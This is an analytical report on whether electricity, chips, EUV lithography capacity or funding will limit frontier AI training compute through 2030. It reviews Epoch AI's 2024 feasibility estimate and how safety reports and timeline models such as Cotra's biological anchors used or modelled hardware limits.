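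War in Iran caused a fuel shock in 2026 by disrupting the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil and gas exports. In April, Epoch AI judged that even a long crisis probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing, but could slow data-centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf states.

Buying the output of an existing power station can be harder than building generators. Amazon signed a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its data centre in Pennsylvania. According to Epoch AI, two utilities tried to cap the purchase at 300 MW, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs.

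Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the biggest proposals from 2025 are multi-gigawatt campuses with their own off-grid power supply. However, a developer can announce a private power station long before it has secured the turbines.

### Spare capacity on the grid

Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoon of the year, so much of it otherwise sits unused. Long and Lee of Goldman Sachs estimate in *Bridging the Gap* (2025) that the American grid could supply another 76–126 GW to customers willing to pause for a few hours whenever demand peaks. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Patel makes a similar argument but estimates about 200 GW, which would come from adding batteries and plants that run only at peaks, though he concedes that the regulation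 would be difficult.

A training run could tolerate such pauses. A site that stopped for five hours on each of 20 days would lose 100 hours, or about 1% of the year. Advisers to the US Energy Department, cited in eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, think companies can also move some work for users between regions. They still expect the country to need more firm power, which is available at any hour.

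Texas has added generation quickly, but much of it produces power only during the day. Maximum solar output on its main grid rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. Over roughly the same period, the value of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour. A solar-powered data centre also needs batteries, gas or a grid connection to run all night.

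### Why Patel expects chips to run short first

Patel agrees that power and data centres were a major bottleneck before 2026. But he argues that more companies can supply them than can make chips, and that those companies can expand faster. He says a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than a year and Amazon has finished some in eight months. This comparison slightly overstates his case, because a gigawatt campus takes about as long as a factory by Epoch AI's measure.

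Patel expects ASML's output of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to be the main limit by 2028 or 2029. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 2 million passes of a wafer through an EUV machine, counting both logic and memory. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes roughly 590,000 passes a year. Each gigawatt of chips occupies about three and a half machines for a year. Patel expects around 700 machines to be in use by the end of the decade, enough for 200 GW of AI chips a year if factories used them for nothing else.

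Electricity might run short before chip output reached that ceiling. With 20–30% added for cooling and other losses, 200 GW of chips a year would need 240–260 GW of new power every year, about a fifth of total US generating capacity. The on-site sources Patel describes would supply hundreds of gigawatts in total by 2030, which could cover only a year or two of such growth. His conclusion holds if chip output stays well below the ceiling. It probably will, since phones and PCs also need EUV machines, and memory and TSMC's wafers are already scarce.

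Patel's case is weaker on labour. The interviewer pointed out that Abilene had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that rate, 100 GW would require 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel called labour a "humongous constraint" but expects companies to avoid most of it by shipping large sections of data centres ready-made from factories in Asia, which they have not yet done on that scale.

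The record up to 2026 mostly supports Patel on chips. He says Google had to put Nvidia chips in its data centres because it couldn't get enough of its own, and TSMC told it to expect only 5–10% more for 2026. TSMC's managers also named wafers, not electricity, as the main limit in January 2026. But according to Patel, late data centres also kept some cloud providers from delivering all the capacity they had promised. The high rental price of H100s doesn't show whether chips or electricity are scarcer, because a rented H100 is already installed and powered, and its price would rise in a shortage of either.

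### Training across several sites

Even when a developer has enough power in total, its largest site may not have enough for its largest run. Grok-3, from February 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to EPRI. If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year from there, they would have reached about 6.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Such a run would occupy every chip at Colossus 2 for about 130 days at 40% of peak speed.

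Developers can get around this by connecting data centres. Each site trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites exchange results over fibre links to keep the copies in sync. EPRI reports that companies have synchronised training across sites 15–50 miles apart, and Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. In October 2025, Epoch AI described a possible 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but thought developers would probably build multi-gigawatt sites first.

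Connecting sites lets a developer use power wherever a utility has some to spare, although it doesn't increase the total supply of electricity. It also makes it easier to divert power from other work to training, as a laboratory can do with its chips in a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies used only about a third of their power for training in 2025, and the rest for experiments and serving users.

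## How can training runs grow faster than the supply of chips?

The largest training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips. In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, frontier training compute has grown about 5× a year since 2020, but chip output only about 2.5× a year since 2024. (Better chips don't explain the gap, because the 2.5× already includes them.)

A laboratory's training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips if it takes a larger share of the world's chips, gives more of its own chips to the final training run, or trains for longer. None of these can go on forever. If a laboratory's largest run used 1% of the world's chips and that share doubled every year, it would need all of them in less than seven years.

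The comparison is slightly inexact because the two rates cover different years. Chip output grew roughly 6× during the rush for H100s in 2023, so supply probably grew faster than training runs that year. Over a longer period, supply has grown more slowly than training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3× a year since 2019.

Both rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year for training compute, and has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Growth in chip output may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia had not yet reported any Rubin sales for the quarter ending in July 2026. Google's chips are some evidence against a slowdown, since Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in the third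 quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

OpenAI is the only leading laboratory to have published its power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents, which means OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold each year. The world's compute stock tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share of it rose.

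The conversion assumes that OpenAI rents the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks the result against OpenAI's reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the bills imply about 506,000 H100e. That would mean OpenAI's compute grew only 3.2× in 2025, hardly faster than the world's total. The estimate of how much compute OpenAI has is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how fast it grew.

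Epoch AI made similar estimates for five laboratories at the end of 2025. The last column compares each median with a world stock of 16 million H100e:

| Laboratory | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
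| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the stock of 16 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but Epoch AI assumes that owners take three months to switch new chips on. If they took six months, 12 million would have been running, and the five laboratories would have had about half. Other users include smaller developers, companies running open models, and systems that recommend posts or generate images.

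Anthropic's computing capacity appears to have grown even faster than OpenAI's, from 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million in one year. But Epoch AI derived the two figures from different sources. The earlier one is based on Anthropic's cloud spending, and the later one mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a rival, estimated Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic's reported cloud spending rose only 2.7× over the same period, though it may have risen fastest towards the end of the year.

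Both companies continued to expand in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute, triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the second quarter were four times what they were a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Higher prices may account for some of that increase, since chip rental prices had risen about 30% that year by May. Anthropic also rented all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from SpaceXAI. The deal raised Anthropic's share of the world's chips and lowered SpaceXAI's without changing the total.

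Google could give DeepMind more compute without buying more chips. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, perhaps 4 million H100 equivalents in operation, but about half of its capacity goes to its cloud business. If Google gave everything to DeepMind, the laboratory would have about 2.5 times as much compute. Google would then have to cut off cloud customers, including Anthropic, and stop running its own recommendation systems, so the practical increase is much smaller.

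Long contracts also make it harder for a company to increase its share of the chip supply quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the total value of the deals named in the filing at roughly $800 billion, most of it in contracts that Anthropic can't leave unless the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the terms. Anthropic buys capacity 12–18 months ahead and pays more per unit when it needs extra at short notice. If a rival decides in 2027 that it needs more chips, much of the new capacity will probably already be under contract.

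### Giving more chips to the final run

AI labs use much of their compute to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, which includes training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers and at least 66% on training, research and its own use of Claude.

Most R&D compute doesn't go to final training runs either. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. It puts the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

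MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. To find the share of that spending that went to final runs, Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each released model, converted that to chip-hours, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the estimate falls to about 12%. That is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could not also remove the experiments behind those models.

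OpenAI could have made its final runs larger without renting more chips, but by less than the factor of ten calculated from its spending. Denain and Wu measured spending, and chips do less work per dollar in experiments because they sit idle between runs or while researchers fix failed jobs. If experiments achieved half the utilisation of final runs, the 9.6% of spending that went to OpenAI's final runs would be about 18% of the FLOP.

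A laboratory that cuts experiments also learns less about how to train its next model. A company behind the frontier can skip some experiments by copying methods that others have shown to work, so we would expect it to spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have fewer competitors to copy from. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to tell whether the pattern holds generally.

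Taking chips away from customers is expensive too. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly $7 for each of the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. Its filing says that customers want more than its compute can supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 analysis that found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If so, laboratories will be tempted to move chips from training to customers rather than the reverse.

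Nobody has published several years of data on the share of a single laboratory's compute that goes to final training runs, so we can't tell how much of the past growth in training compute came from raising that share.

### Training for longer

Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have grown about 1.4× longer each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×, based on 38 models. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The trend can't continue for long, because a developer that trains for too long ends up with a worse model than it could have made by starting later.

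Suppose a laboratory has to finish a model by a fixed date and is choosing when to start. If it starts later, it has less time to train but can use better chips and better algorithms. When these improve together at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of a run of length L is proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and that computing power per dollar improves 1.35× a year. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty in the inputs gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

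The trend in run length reaches this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. At a growth rate of 1.4× a year, a typical frontier run would already have lasted about seven months in November 2026, so runs could lengthen by less than 20% before reaching the limit.

A chip shortage could raise the limit on how long a training run should last, because a developer that can't get newer chips by waiting has less reason to wait. If hardware stopped improving and algorithms still improved 3× a year, the best length would rise to about 11 months. Developers can also add newly delivered chips to a run that has already started, so they lose less by starting early. However, a laboratory that trains for 11 months may lose customers to a competitor that releases sooner.

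Longer runs and a larger share of the world's chips are together enough to explain the recent growth. If a laboratory's compute grows 4× a year and its runs get 1.4× longer each year, it can increase training compute 5.6× a year without taking compute from experiments. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year. If runs also get 1.4× longer each year, the compute used by a run that fills the largest site grows at a similar rate, 4.6× a year. Once runs stop getting longer, the number of chips in the largest run, counted in H100e, would have to grow 5× a year instead of 3.6× to stay on trend.

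### When does the room run out?

A simple calculation gives a rough date. Suppose the largest run uses 1% of the world's computing capacity while it is under way, and that no run could ever use more than 20%. The time left is:

years = log(highest possible share ÷ present share) ÷ log(growth of runs ÷ growth of supply)

With runs growing 5× a year and supply 2.5×, this is log(20) ÷ log(2), or about 4.3 years. (Supply here means the installed stock, which eventually grows at the same rate as output if output growth stays steady.)

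The 1% is close to what Epoch AI's data imply for the end of 2025. The largest training run in the data is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Running at 40% of peak speed for 100 days, it would have needed about 145,000 H100s, or 0.9% of the 16 million H100e then in operation. Starting from that share, training runs could grow faster than the chip supply until mid-2030.

But laboratories may have trained larger models without disclosing their size. On the 5× trend, the largest run in November 2026 would use all 1.5 million H100e in Colossus 2. If the world stock had grown 2.5× a year, it would be around 36 million H100e by then, and the run would use about 4% of it. In that case, the room for runs to grow faster than the chip stock would run out in early 2029.

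The 20% ceiling is more of a guess. To reach it, a laboratory would need something like 40% of the world's chips and would have to put half of them into one run. OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025, so by the same rule its ceiling would have been about 5%. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which the two leading laboratories start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their combined share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, or 40% each if split evenly. A 20% ceiling is therefore possible by about 2030, but only if two companies use most of the world's AI chips.

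Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each affects the result:

| Assumption | Years until the room runs out |
|---|---|
| Original example | 4.3 |
| Runs grow 4× a year | 6.4 |
| Runs grow 6× a year | 3.4 |
| Supply grows 3× a year | 5.9 |
| Runs grow 4× and supply grows 3× | 10.4 |
| One run can use at most 5% | 2.3 |
| One run can use at most 40% | 5.3 |
| The largest run already uses 4% | 2.3 |

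How long training runs can grow faster than the chip supply depends mostly on the gap between the two growth rates. If training compute grows 4× a year instead of 5×, which is still inside Epoch AI's interval, they can do so for about two more years. Raising the ceiling on a single run's share of the world's chips would add as much time only if that share could reach 80%. If training compute grows 4× a year and supply grows 3×, as the stock did in 2025, runs can keep outgrowing supply for more than a decade.

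The present share also matters, mainly because outsiders know little about it. Longer runs barely change the date. Extending runs from seven months to 8.6 delays it by about three months, and even a limit of 14 months, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would delay it by only about a year.

### Why supply matters more after that

A laboratory that can still increase its share of the world's chips can train at full size even in a year when chip output falls short. Suppose a memory shortage leaves the world's stock 20% smaller than planned. A run that needed 1% of the planned stock now needs 1.25% of the actual stock, which a rich company can probably get by outbidding someone else. A run that already uses the largest share its developer can get has to shrink by 20%, unless the developer finds ways to use its chips more efficiently.

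Growth also slows in normal years. If training compute can grow only as fast as supply, at 2.5× a year instead of 5×, a tenfold increase takes 2.5 years rather than 1.4. Laboratories would also find it harder to get more chips by paying more. At present they can buy chips that would otherwise go to advertising systems and smaller developers, but if they already use most of the world's chips, they would mainly bid against each other and raise prices.

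For training runs to keep growing at the old rate, the whole industry would have to build faster. Epoch AI estimates that companies were spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Computing power per dollar has improved 1.49× a year since 2023, so for compute to grow 4× a year, spending would have to rise about 2.7× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that would be $2.7 trillion in 2028 and over $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

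Epoch AI doesn't expect AI progress to stop abruptly if the money falls short. The compute stock would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, and researchers could keep improving their methods and training new models on the chips they already had.

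## How much training compute did supply studies say could exist by 2030?

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a developer could probably train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Several influential reports have since repeated the estimate, but most added little new evidence about the supply of chips or power.

The figure is where the trend was already heading. Training compute had been growing about 4× a year, faster than mobile phone adoption (2× a year) or solar installation (1.5×) at their peaks. Meta had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, so six more years of growth would give:

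3.8 × 10²⁵ × 4.1⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Epoch AI looked at four things that could prevent a run of this size: too little electricity, too few chips, too little training data, and delays in passing results between chips. It estimated how much electricity, how many chips and how much data one developer could obtain by 2030, and how large a run each of the four limits would allow. Its ranges are 80% intervals, which leave a 10% chance of a lower value and a 10% chance of a higher one.

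### Chips

To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a developer would need 16 million H100s running for six months at 40% of their 8-bit peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

To estimate supply, Epoch AI began with packaging and memory, the scarcest components in 2024. TSMC expected to more than double its CoWoS packaging capacity that year and planned to increase it by 60% a year until 2026. SK Hynix expected demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow 60% a year, while an outside analyst firm expected production to grow 45%. Sales forecasts from TSMC and AMD implied that the number of AI chips would grow about 35% or 60% a year, after allowing for higher prices. Epoch AI settled on a range of 30–100% for annual growth in chip supply.

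Over six years, growth of 30% a year multiplies output by about 5, while growth of 100% multiplies it by 64. Epoch AI also assumed that chips would get 44% faster each year, so chip output in H100e would grow between 1.9× and 2.9× a year. (It has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024.)

Epoch AI estimated leading-edge logic wafer production at 100,000–330,000 a month, growing 5–20% a year. It projected that factories would make 10–37 million wafers in total by 2030, with about 20% going to data-centre GPUs. That share seemed modest at the time. One wafer yields about 28 H100s, so the 2 million H100s Nvidia might ship in 2024 would need only 71,000 wafers, about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity.

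The wafer figures fit the middle of the 30–100% growth range better than the top. Starting from Epoch AI's central figure of 2.2 million wafers a year, 20% of output in 2030 would be 0.6–1.3 million wafers, enough for the number of AI chips to grow roughly 40–60% a year. Doubling the number every year would take about 4.6 million wafers in 2030, most or all of the leading-edge supply. Epoch AI also considered an extreme case in which TSMC used all its 5 nm and newer capacity for AI chips from 2024 onwards, which would raise the ceiling to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

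One developer can only get some of these chips. Epoch AI estimated that a single laboratory might own 10–40% of the world's stock. Its best guess was a third, because at the start of 2024 Google had between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100e out of a world total of 1.5–3.5 million. It then assumed that the laboratory would use 80% of its chips for training. The reasoning is that if serving users in 2030 takes as much compute as training did in 2029, and training has grown fourfold, then training takes four units out of every five. One run could therefore use:

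33% × 80% ≈ 26% of the world's chips

The range around this is 16–40%. Finally, Epoch AI assumed that the run would last two to nine months.

The median result is 100 million H100e for a single run. That implies a world stock of about 385 million, some 19 times the stock in May 2026. In a little over four months, those chips could perform:

100 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 11.2 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

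The full range is 20–400 million H100e, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

The 26% share looks high, partly because Google's stock included chips it rented to cloud customers. OpenAI, the largest lab at the end of 2025, had only about 11% of the world's chips, and final runs took less than a tenth of its R&D compute spending in 2024. The median ceiling is 4.5 times what the trend requires, which leaves some room for error. But if one run could use only 6% of the world's chips, the ceiling would fall to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly what the trend requires.

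### Electricity, data and latency

To estimate how much power an on-trend run would need, Epoch AI started from the 27 MW that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The new run would be about 5,000 times larger. However, Epoch AI expected chips to become 4× as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last 3× as long:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

A single campus might supply 1–5 GW, enough for a training run of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Even a 5 GW campus would take more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

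A developer could get more power by spreading a training run across many sites. American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, they would have 90 GW by 2030, and other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. A run using 26% of that would draw about 8 GW. After allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI gives a range of 2–45 GW, enough for 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

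The range is wide partly because AI can use only the capacity left over from other uses. If total capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, AI would have only about 11 GW and a single run about 3 GW, half of what the trend requires. The central estimate now looks low, since the world's AI data centres already had about 30 GW at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens of data, counting images and video as well as text. That would be enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Latency, the minimum time that chips need to finish one step before they can start the next, would cap runs at somewhere between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

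### Why the lowest ceiling decides

A developer needs enough of everything at once, so the largest feasible run is the smallest of the four ceilings:

| Constraint | Low end (FLOP) | High end (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ | 10³² |

Overall, power sets the lowest limit on training compute. The geometric midpoint of its range is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which matches both Epoch AI's final figure and the size a training run would reach if it stayed on trend.

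If power is as likely to fall below the middle of its range as above it, there is only an even chance that it would support an on-trend run. As a rough estimate, treating each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about an 80% chance that chips would be sufficient and an 82% chance that data would be. If the constraints were independent, all of them would be sufficient about a third of the time. Even if they were perfectly correlated, the chance would be no better than half.

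Epoch AI nevertheless judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. This makes sense if its power estimate is too low, and Epoch AI did mean it to be conservative. Epoch AI assumed that power for data centres would grow no faster than utilities and analysts forecast, although a developer planning three to five years ahead could pay for new power stations.

Epoch AI didn't treat the constraints as fully independent. It assumed a correlation of 0.5 between growth in American data-centre power and growth in chip production, because companies that invest heavily in one will probably invest in the other. It also correlated both with the length of the training run, at a published value of +0.5, but the sign looks wrong. Epoch AI expects developers to train for longer when power or chips are scarce, which implies a negative correlation. A positive one would pair scarce chips with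 short runs and make the ranges too wide.

### What the estimate leaves out

Epoch AI examined how large a training run a developer could carry out if it was willing to pay for it. It estimated that the chips for a three-month run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost around $200 billion. It thought it plausible that companies would spend that much, but did not try to predict whether they would. A forecaster who expects a run of this size in 2030 therefore needs a separate argument about investment.

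The supply estimates also depend on AI companies' spending, because TSMC and SK Hynix would build less chipmaking capacity if it fell. Suppliers have a reason to sound optimistic, since investors reward expected growth. TSMC's packaging plans are better evidence than AMD's sales forecast, because TSMC had already opened a large new packaging plant. Utilities seem to have forecast too little growth. Dominion, the largest utility in Northern Virginia, planned for data-centre power to grow 10–15% a year, after demand had grown 24% a year.

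Epoch AI's ranges cover faster and slower growth but not interruptions such as a war over Taiwan, a new export ban or an earthquake at TSMC's factories. The chance that chip supply will fall short of 10²⁹ FLOP is therefore somewhat higher than the 10% that Epoch's range implies.

It also left out the "memory wall", the time chips lose waiting for data from memory, even though it expected this to be a tighter limit than latency on the hardware of the time. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) included the memory wall in a theoretical model of training. It found that with most 2024 technology, moving data within and between chips starts to lower utilisation once a three-month run exceeds about 10²⁸ FLOP. The fastest specialised networks then available would raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP, and a run of more than about 10³¹ FLOP would be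 infeasible.

An on-trend run in 2030 would therefore need better networking than most clusters had in 2024, or more time. If utilisation fell from 40% to 20%, the developer would need twice as many chips for the same run, and the margin in the median chip estimate would shrink from 4.5× to about 2.3×. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought that larger batches of data and wider, shallower models could allow much bigger runs, but that both might be hard to achieve.

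### How others used the result

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a government-backed review by independent experts, warned that chip production might limit the growth of compute. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that the industry could probably overcome this problem, citing as evidence Epoch AI's study, which came out between the two editions.

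Some of Epoch AI's numbers differ in the 2025 edition. The 2025 edition puts the run that chip production could support at 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI's median of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP is only about 45,000 times. It also gives 1–5 GW as the power that the largest runs will need in 2030, whereas in Epoch AI's study that was the power a single campus could supply, and the on-trend run needed 6 GW. The 2025 edition adds a warning about data movement, citing estimates that runs will become impossible at some size between 10,000 and 10 million times GPT-4's. The low end of that range is the size that the experts otherwise consider feasible.

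The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the passage on chips almost unchanged. It uses a newer source to raise the power requirement to 4–16 GW, but its figures for compute growth are inconsistent. According to the summary, training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits. According to the main text, it would grow about 3,000-fold if the trend continued. Starting from Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the first figure gives 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the second gives 1.5 × 10³⁰, which is above Epoch AI's median chip ceiling. The report also lists chip manufacturing, energy and investment among the constraints on which evidence is limited, so its agreement with Epoch AI is not independent confirmation.

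Google DeepMind relied on the study in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) to argue that compute could plausibly keep growing at its recent rate for another five years. The paper adds no supply data of its own. It pairs 100 million H100e with a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but Epoch AI's figure for that many chips was 9 × 10²⁹. The mix-up may come from another passage, where Epoch AI estimated that the world would need close to 100 million H100e for an on-trend run if one laboratory could get only a fifth of them. The error understates Epoch AI's ceiling, so it doesn't undermine Google DeepMind's argument.

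*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers the 500 systems mentioned earlier, projects that the largest supercomputer will have about 2 million chips in 2030 if its chip count keeps growing 1.6× a year. For supply, the paper reuses Epoch AI's growth range of 1.3× to 2× a year, which gives annual production of 7.4–144 million chips. The largest system would then use between 1% and 27% of a year's output. Even with the slowest supply growth, the system would be feasible, but only if one developer could buy more than a quarter of all the AI chips made that year.

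Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extrapolates growth of 4–5× a year to a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. That is half the size of the on-trend run in the 2024 study, but the report estimates that it would need about 10 GW, up from 6 GW in that study. The main reason is probably that Epoch AI changed its assumption about how long runs would last. In 2024, it assumed that they would become three times as long, but in the later report it suggested that their length might level off, citing reports of runs lasting about two months. Without longer runs, the 2024 method gives about 8 GW for 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the new estimate.

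The later report also has more evidence on funding. AI companies' revenue had been growing about 3× a year, and the spending plans of developers and chipmakers were consistent with the compute trend until at least 2028. Epoch AI mentions regulation, an economic downturn and war as events that could disrupt investment, but again does not model them.

Its figures for installed chips suggest that supply could be tighter than the report implies. The total capacity of leading AI chips was growing 2.3× a year, and a frontier run used about 2.5% of it while operating. Epoch AI concluded that runs had room to grow faster than the total. But if runs grow 4× a year for five years without getting longer, the largest one will need:

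2.5% × (4 ÷ 2.3)⁵ ≈ 40% of the world's chips

This is the top of the 16–40% range that Epoch AI, writing in 2024, considered possible. If training compute grew 5× a year, the run would need about 120% of the world's chips. But if the largest run began at 1% of the world's chips, as the estimate for Grok 4 suggests, it would need only about 16% after five years of 4× annual growth. If it began at 2.5% but the chip stock grew 2.5× a year, it would need 26%.

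## How do AI timeline models represent hardware limits?

Most AI timeline models treat hardware limits as gradual. Older models estimate how much computing a developer could afford, while newer ones assume that chip supply grows more slowly or that fast expansion is more expensive. None of the main models appears to include a probability that chip supply will suddenly fall, so their forecasts implicitly assume that factories keep running.

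### Money as the limit

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) strongly influenced how AI safety researchers think about timelines. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra uses comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute training such a model would take, then estimates when a developer could afford it.

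According to Epoch AI's summary of her AI timelines report, Cotra assumes that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen about a millionfold. Cotra also assumes that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She based the price trend on historical data and the cap on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

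The starting point is a $1 billion run in 2025 at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From there, training compute grows by:

2^(1/2.5) × 2^(1/2) ≈ 1.32 × 1.41 ≈ 1.9× a year

This is far below the recent 5× a year, because Cotra expected spending to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. If American GDP is about $24 trillion in 2025 and grows 3% a year, spending reaches the cap around 2042. After that, training compute grows only about 1.4× a year.

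Cotra's model does not include how many chips manufacturers can make. A shortage could affect its forecast only by raising the price of computing or by making developers less willing to pay. The model gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 47% by 2050. Its median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Other forecasters have disagreed with these inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares them with answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) expected the price of computing to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. At those rates, training compute would grow about 1.3× a year.

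The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI published as an interactive model in 2023, bases its compute estimate on scaling laws, the measured relationship between a language model's compute and its errors, instead of on the brain. It treats hardware much as Cotra does. It assumes that the largest run costs $61 million in 2023 and that spending then grows 146–246% a year, or about 2.5× to 3.5×. Growth slows as spending nears a limit of 0.0137–1.46% of world output. The ranges for growth and the limit are 80% intervals. The growth rate comes from historical training costs, but Epoch AI calls the limit tentative.

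To convert dollars into FLOP, the model extrapolates the speed of top GPUs and adds an allowance for more specialised hardware. It assumes a GPU costs $5,000 no matter how many the developer buys. The middle of its range for the spending limit is about 0.14% of world output, or $165 billion, which is enough to buy 33 million GPUs and use them for their entire working lives. If a GPU lasts three years but the run takes only four months, the developer would need about 300 million GPUs at once to do the same amount of computing. The model does not account for whether manufacturers could produce that many.

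The model softens the effect of a hardware slowdown by assuming that owners would keep chips longer. When chips improve 30% a year, owners replace them after three years. If chips stopped improving, owners would use each one for 12 years, so a dollar would buy four times as many FLOP over the chip's life. This makes sense for the cost of a chip, but a developer who needs a large cluster this year can't train on the computation its chips will do ten years from now.

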